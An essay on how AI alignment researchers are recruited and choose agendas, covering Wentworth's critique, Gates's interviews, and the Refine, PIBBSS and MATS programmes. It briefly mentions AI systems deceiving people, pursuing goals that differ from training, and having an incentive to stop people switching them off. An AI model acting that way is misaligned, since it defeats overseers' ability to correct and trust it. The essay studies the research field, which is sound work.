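In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth compares alignment researchers to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. He argues that newcomers choose problems on which they can make progress, whether or not those are the problems that matter. Wentworth had hoped the field would settle on a productive shared approach, but by the time he wrote, that hope was "basically dead".

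If Wentworth's diagnosis is right, work will pile up where results come quickly, however people enter the field. AE Studio's 2024 survey is consistent with this. The researchers surveyed favoured evaluations and interpretability over theory, yet most doubted that current research would solve alignment before AGI arrived. They might have been more hopeful if they thought they were working on the decisive problems. But someone who doubts that any approach will succeed in time can still sensibly choose the one with the best chance, so the survey doesn't prove the diagnosis.

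His argument weakens the selection claim more when combined with his impression that most people who entered the field between April 2022 and April 2023 did so because of Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity". If both are true, rationalist writing was still recruiting people, but many of them went on to do experimental work that Yudkowsky thinks is hopeless. The writing would then have influenced who joined and how worried they were, but had much less effect on what they did next.

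One reader of *The Field of AI Alignment* thought Wentworth had left out MIRI's part in the decline of theory. MIRI was the best-known advocate of agent foundations, so when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. On this account, a newcomer in 2023 who would have enjoyed theory and been good at it might still have avoided it because its leaders had given up.

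### Whether theory helps with current systems

Some of the strongest doubts about agent foundations come from people who enjoy it. One early contributor, whose idea led to a well-known result about cooperation between programs, called it an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI companies are now building.

The result concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each follows the rule "cooperate if I can prove that the other will cooperate with me". The programs will cooperate, although it may seem that each would wait forever for the other. If a proof existed that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. The logician Martin Löb proved that when a formal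 system can prove that a particular statement is true if it is provable, it can also prove the statement itself. The programs can therefore prove that they will both cooperate.

The proof relies on each program having readable code that follows an exact rule. A neural network has billions of parameters, and no one has been able to extract such a rule from one. Another of Ngo's readers thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, so any neat theory would need wildly unrealistic assumptions.

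Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, though he conceded that some fields have stayed messy. He also pointed to expected utility theory, the account of rational choice that economists use. He thinks agent foundations could produce something as powerful, but admits most people outside the subject doubt this. Another reader observed that only a handful of people have seriously tried, while deep learning has received enormous effort.

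So far, theory has shaped the questions experimenters ask more than the methods they use. One defender of theoretical work credited it with the ideas of deceptive AI and of goals that differ from the training objective, and researchers now look for both in real models. RLHF, by contrast, came from experiments. This record fits the doubters' prediction that engineers will find the methods that work, but it doesn't show that those methods will work on systems much more capable than people.

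Readers of Ngo's history also argued about the steam engine. One said it came more than a century before thermodynamics, and concluded that engineering can advance well ahead of science. Another answered that James Watt's engine depended on the work of his friend Joseph Black, who discovered latent heat, the heat that water absorbs as it turns to steam without getting hotter. Black's research was experimental, somewhere between pure theory and building bigger engines. Among the four agendas, mechanistic interpretability comes closest to that kind of work, and Olah's route into the field is one of the open cells in the table.

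## What happened when programmes recruited differently

Since 2022, several programmes have tried recruiting different kinds of people, which provides a rough test of whether the way researchers enter the field affects what they work on. Recruits' backgrounds affected which problems they could make progress on, but the choice of mentors and the arrival of capable language models probably mattered at least as much.

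### Gates's interviews with machine-learning researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, presented the case for worrying about AI to 97 AI researchers, one at a time. Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, according to the project's *Interviews* page, and found the other five through recommendations. The invitation email offered payment and didn't mention AI safety. Very few people replied, which Gates thinks biased the sample towards friendly researchers.

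Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates first asked whether AI could ever replace all current human jobs, and then presented two arguments. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. For example, a company might tell an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, but nobody knows how to express "without exploiting anyone" mathematically. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off.

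About 76% of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the 95 who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point, including 30 who had not heard of alignment before. Plenty of people who have never read the Sequences evidently find the argument convincing. But 58 people called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 took both positions in a single conversation.

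Far fewer people wanted to work on the problem. Of the 55 people whose answers Gates recorded, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of them said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. The true share is probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments. If these researchers are typical, accepting the argument is common in machine learning, and alignment researchers differ in having acted on it.

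In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates looked for traits that predicted sympathy or interest. Researchers were rarely concerned unless they believed AGI would arrive, and those who expected it sooner were more interested in alignment research. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (a correlation of 0.37). Those who accepted them also had a higher average h-index (the largest number h such that a person has h papers with at least h citations each). These results are evidence against the idea that the arguments appeal mainly to people on the margins of the profession. But Gates tested many relationships without correcting for their number, so some of the patterns may be due to chance.

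Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Fifty-one percent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. None of that 15% had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. Field later had AI experts read a single passage and found no such effect. An hour's conversation may persuade people better than a few pages, or people may overstate how much they changed their minds when a friendly interviewer asks.

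### Technical and philosophical introductions

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) tested introductions to AI safety on a separate sample of about 28 authors from leading machine-learning conferences. Everyone read or watched the same eight pieces and rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* was the most popular with participants, followed by a talk by Gates about the interviews, an essay by Sam Bowman addressed to researchers who work on language, and then pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. The three least popular pieces were by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which Gates and Burns describe as favourites among effective altruists. In their comments, participants objected to philosophical approaches, speculation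 and an emphasis on existential risk, and asked for empirical evidence.

The ranking only partly fits the idea that technical introductions attract machine-learning researchers and philosophical ones put them off. Steinhardt's series defends the use of thought experiments, so these readers will apparently listen to a case for philosophy when a machine-learning researcher makes it. One commenter suggested swapping the authors' names to see how much their status mattered. Status can't be the whole explanation, since Gates, who was not an AI researcher, ranked above Christiano, who was.

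Other commenters pointed out that the popular pieces differ in content as well as style. Steinhardt barely mentions alignment in the posts that participants read, while Carlsmith argues directly that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Participants may have disliked that conclusion however anyone presented it. Gates agreed that this difference was important. The survey also didn't ask how much each piece changed participants' minds, which would have been more useful for studying recruitment than how much they enjoyed it.

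Introducing the field differently could attract people who want to solve a different problem. One commenter worried that gentler material would lead researchers to topics with less bearing on existential safety. If that commenter was right, a field that had recruited with Steinhardt's essays from the start might have had more machine-learning researchers but fewer people working on the danger that concerned Yudkowsky.

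### Refine

Refine was a programme that recruited unusual people in the hope of producing new research agendas. Conjecture, an alignment company in London, ran it from August to October 2022 with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argues that the field needed many more approaches, and that existing mentors steered newcomers towards a few established ones. Adam Shimi, who ran the programme, looked for resourceful people whose ways of thinking were unorthodox by the alignment community's standards. He hoped each would develop a radically different agenda, as Christiano and Wentworth had.

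Shimi chose five people, four from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Only one of the five was relatively new to alignment. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment researchers reason, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting feedback and writing. Shimi mentored them himself as a generalist, so that they wouldn't inherit a specialist's assumptions.

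None of the five participants in Refine met the programme's own target, according to Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one needed more training. All five said they would highly recommend the programme, and together they had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum.

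Shimi's first explanation was recruitment. He had advertised on EA and rationalist websites and chat groups, and the applicants were alike in many ways. He wrote that there was no chance of ending up with a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strongly for independence and spent more time looking for flaws in participants' models of alignment. He planned no further cohorts, partly because he had come to doubt the goal. He thought that training people to find new directions left somebody else to answer the hardest question, which was what it would take to solve alignment.

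Refine supports the selection claim more directly than any other programme, because the person in charge blamed its familiar ideas on recruiting familiar kinds of people. But new agendas are rare. If each participant had a 10% chance of producing one, a group of five would produce none 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The programme was also very short, at three months, and all five participants had the same mentor.

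### PIBBSS

PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, recruited from much further afield. Its first summer fellowship, in 2022, looked for people with graduate-level research experience in fields that study natural or social systems, and paired 20 fellows with 14 alignment mentors for 12 weeks. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and the study of complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and three from biology. The others were economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. Many had little or no previous contact with AI risk, so the organisers ran a six-week reading group before the fellowship began.

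PIBBSS sorted the resulting work into six areas.

| Area | Fellows (approximate) | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 5 | 4 |
| Alignment of complex systems | 4 | 3 |
| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | 2 | 2 |
| Foundations of prosaic alignment | 5 | 5 |
| Ethics of machine learning | 2 | 2 |
| Experimental and applied prosaic alignment | 2 | 2 |

About 11 of the 20 fellows worked in the first three areas, which all concern the conceptual foundations of intelligent systems. People can evidently take up theory-first work without coming through LessWrong. PIBBSS explains that the questions in these areas resemble those philosophers and complex-systems researchers already ask, so fellows and mentors shared much of their vocabulary. Roughly half of the projects in the three areas gained momentum.

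Fellows found it harder to apply their knowledge to prosaic alignment. An evolutionary biologist who wanted to explain something about deep learning first had to work out which parts of a neural network's training resemble evolution. Mentors were less excited by the results, and most of the successful projects on prosaic foundations were by fellows who already knew some machine learning. A person's academic background therefore affected which agenda they could contribute to, whatever they believed about catastrophe.

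The fellows also brought academic habits. PIBBSS suspects that academic incentives led them to aim for papers when a forum post would have been quicker, and it counts the shortage of finished output among the programme's main failings. Its planned response combined socialisation, by encouraging faster publication, with selection, by being more careful about accepting people with competing academic commitments.

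The organisers judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research, and they wanted to run the fellowship again. Eight of the ten mentors who completed a survey considered the fellowship at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. The organisers were less satisfied with their recruitment from law, political theory and similar subjects.

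The programme continues as Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. Its *Apply to the Inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship*, with a deadline in July 2026, invites applications from linguists and people in the humanities. PrincInt also advertised a postdoctoral position for 2026 on the mathematics of interpretability, including methods that physicists use to relate a system's small-scale and large-scale behaviour. In that position, recruits bring new tools from their own field to an agenda that machine-learning researchers had already made popular.

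### MATS

MATS is far larger than Refine or PIBBSS, and most of its mentors already have a research direction. According to Transformer, applications rose about twentyfold in the three years to late 2025. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS reports making 120 offers to around 2,200 applicants, or about 5.5%. Applicants could choose among five tracks: empirical research, policy and strategy, technical governance, theory, and compute infrastructure. MATS originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security.

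MATS's early intake was close to the traditional one. A commenter on Refine's retrospective wrote in 2022 that MATS had so far recruited almost entirely from the EA, rationalist and AI safety communities. MATS reports that 52% of presentations in its winter 2023–24 cohort featured interpretability research. That fits badly with the strict version of the selection claim, which holds that rationalist recruitment reliably produces theorists, though the commenter's impression is only a rough guide to who took part a year later.

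For the empirical track in 2026, MATS published the formula it used to score applicants:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

MATS scores technical execution as 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics, so mathematics is only 7% of the total. It also multiplies the research score according to how relevant an applicant's experience is to the projects they want to join, by 1 if it is directly relevant, 0.85 if adjacent and 0.6 if distant. If two applicants would otherwise score 80 on everything, the one with directly relevant experience gets a total of 80 and the one with distant experience gets 64. A neuroscientist of the kind PIBBSS recruited could easily lose a place this way. The formula makes sense for choosing people who can start experiments quickly, but it also favours applicants with experience of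 what the mentors already do.

The alumni data cover credentials better than entry routes. In a 2024 MATS survey, 40% of respondents had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% a master's and 20% a doctorate. In a survey from the third quarter of 2025, about 35 of 106 respondents, summed across the cohorts MATS lists, had published at a top conference since the programme. This suggests that alumni don't avoid academic venues, though successful alumni were probably more likely to answer. The 2025 survey is a poor guide to where alumni work. Its written summary puts 50–80% or more at AI safety organisations, but the accompanying table puts at least 83% of every cohort there and also lists most of the same people at frontier AI companies.

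### Whether applicants, mentors or funders choose the agendas

At MATS, mentors have the most direct control. For the winter 2024–25 programme, 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 scholars. MATS expected to have room for 80 and wanted to allocate places according to experts' opinions of different research directions. This limits how much applicants' interests can affect the mix of research. For example, if theory mentors were given 8 of the 80 places, a tenth of the cohort would work on theory even if half of applicants preferred it.

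Mentors also help decide who gets in. Until 2026 each research group reviewed its own applicants, and the groups still rank the finalists. Neel Nanda, who mentors interpretability research, has set applicants a research test that takes about 12 hours. MATS advises applicants that strong references from known researchers also matter, which favours people who already have contacts in the field. Once fellows have started, mentors rate them on "mission alignment" as well as research ability, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*.

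Newcomers do sometimes change direction. One former scholar joined Evan Hubinger's group on deceptive AI, became interested in how AI systems develop during training, and helped organise the conferences that led to a new agenda, developmental interpretability. Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo Research almost certainly wouldn't exist without the programme, because its founders got to know one another there. MATS, which is built on apprenticeship, helped start a new agenda, while Refine, which was designed to do so, did not. But MATS has had many times as many participants, so its approach doesn't necessarily give each person a better chance of starting one.

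Funders' influence is harder to trace. In *MATS mentor selection*, Filan thanks Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the donors who made the 2024 programmes possible. Donors can decide how many places exist and may influence which mentors seem worth supporting. But funders have supported conceptual as well as experimental work. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, backed Refine's search for new concepts.

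These comparisons can't separate the effect of recruitment from other differences between the programmes. Applicants choose programmes partly for the work on offer, so a philosopher interested in agency is more likely to apply to PIBBSS, and a programmer who likes studying how models work internally is more likely to apply to MATS. The programmes also ran at different times. Refine and the first PIBBSS fellowship both finished before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, while the MATS cohort that favoured interpretability began about a year after the release. PrincInt's later interest in interpretability suggests that PIBBSS's first fellows might have chosen different projects if they had started in 2024.

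MATS could run a better test using its ranked lists of applicants. It could ask every applicant how they came to alignment and what they most want to work on, then ask again two years later. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off for an offer should start out similar, so any later difference in their agendas would mostly reflect the programme. MATS could also measure the effect of mentors by randomly assigning people whom two groups both wanted to one of those groups.
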